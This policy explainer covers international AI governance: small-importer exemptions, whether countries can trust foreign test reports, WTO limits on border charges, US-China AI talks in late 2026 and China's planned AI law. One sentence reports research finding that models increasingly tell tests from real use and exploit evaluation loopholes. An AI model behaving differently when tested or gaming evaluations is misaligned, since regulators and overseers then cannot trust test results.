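The EU also exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year. The European Commission estimated that this would spare about 90% of importers while covering 99% of the emissions. A similar exemption for small AI developers would make sense for fraud, where the total damage comes from many separate cases, but it could exempt the one small developer whose model helps someone make a weapon.

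### Can one country trust another's tests?

An AI regulator may have only a foreign laboratory's test report to rely on, whereas a shipping inspector can look at a fire door directly. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so even an honest laboratory can reach the wrong conclusion. A developer can also change a model after the test, so the regulator needs enough access to repeat some tests on the version on sale.

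That access could expose trade secrets. Trager and colleagues would have national regulators inspect their own countries' leading developers, which keeps secrets within each country but requires other countries to trust those regulators. They think a country could sometimes recommend a standard without revealing the research behind it, although other governments would then find the recommendation less persuasive. Governments could start with tests that reveal few secrets, such as checking whether a model gives instructions for terrorist attacks.

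### Trade law and retaliation

Trager and colleagues think import restrictions on uncertified AI could comply with WTO rules, which allow countries to protect health and national security. A government might have to show that its restriction has an important purpose, helps achieve it and doesn't limit trade more than necessary. Following an agreed international standard would strengthen its case. The researchers accept that it is debatable whether existing trade agreements cover AI.

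A border charge is also difficult because WTO members agreed in 1998 not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing that promise for more than 25 years. A fee on all developers who don't test, domestic or foreign, would be easier to defend than a charge on foreign developers alone.

Retaliation may deter governments more than a lawsuit would. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against American restrictions over distillation. A small country that depends on American chips and Chinese factories would take a serious risk by acting first, but the risk would be smaller if it acted with many others.

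### Models that cross no border post

In *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling*, Tong (2026) argues that governments can't embargo software the way they embargo hardware. But a bank or software company has auditors, contracts and a regulator, so a government could forbid it from building on an uncertified model. This would reduce everyday risks, but it wouldn't stop criminals.

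Because chips cross borders, export limits could slow U's next model, even if nothing can recall the last one. Tong warns that denying access pushes other countries to develop alternatives faster. Comments by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent partly support her. He said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, although he thought it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

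### What have the United States and China agreed?

Any agreement on AI safety that left out the United States or China would miss most of the leading developers. In Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

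On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be a first step towards common standards. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

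Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards, Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

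None of these announcements requires a developer to test a model before selling it. The warning channel could still help, because a government with no power to withdraw a dangerous model might tell the other government about it. The two leaders plan to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What did China announce in November 2026?

On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. He also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no single national AI law and gives no date for one.

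Three weeks later, China's market regulator said the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 of them cover general subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with several countries on a guideline for risks from generative AI, including deepfakes and model poisoning.

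These standards give China some influence over what a future agreement would require, because a government can more easily defend an import rule that follows an international standard. But a standard for smart factories won't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A shared test for that would matter much more to R than the number of standards.

R should also watch whether the new law covers exports, or keeps the exemption in China's 2023 rules for developers that sell only abroad.
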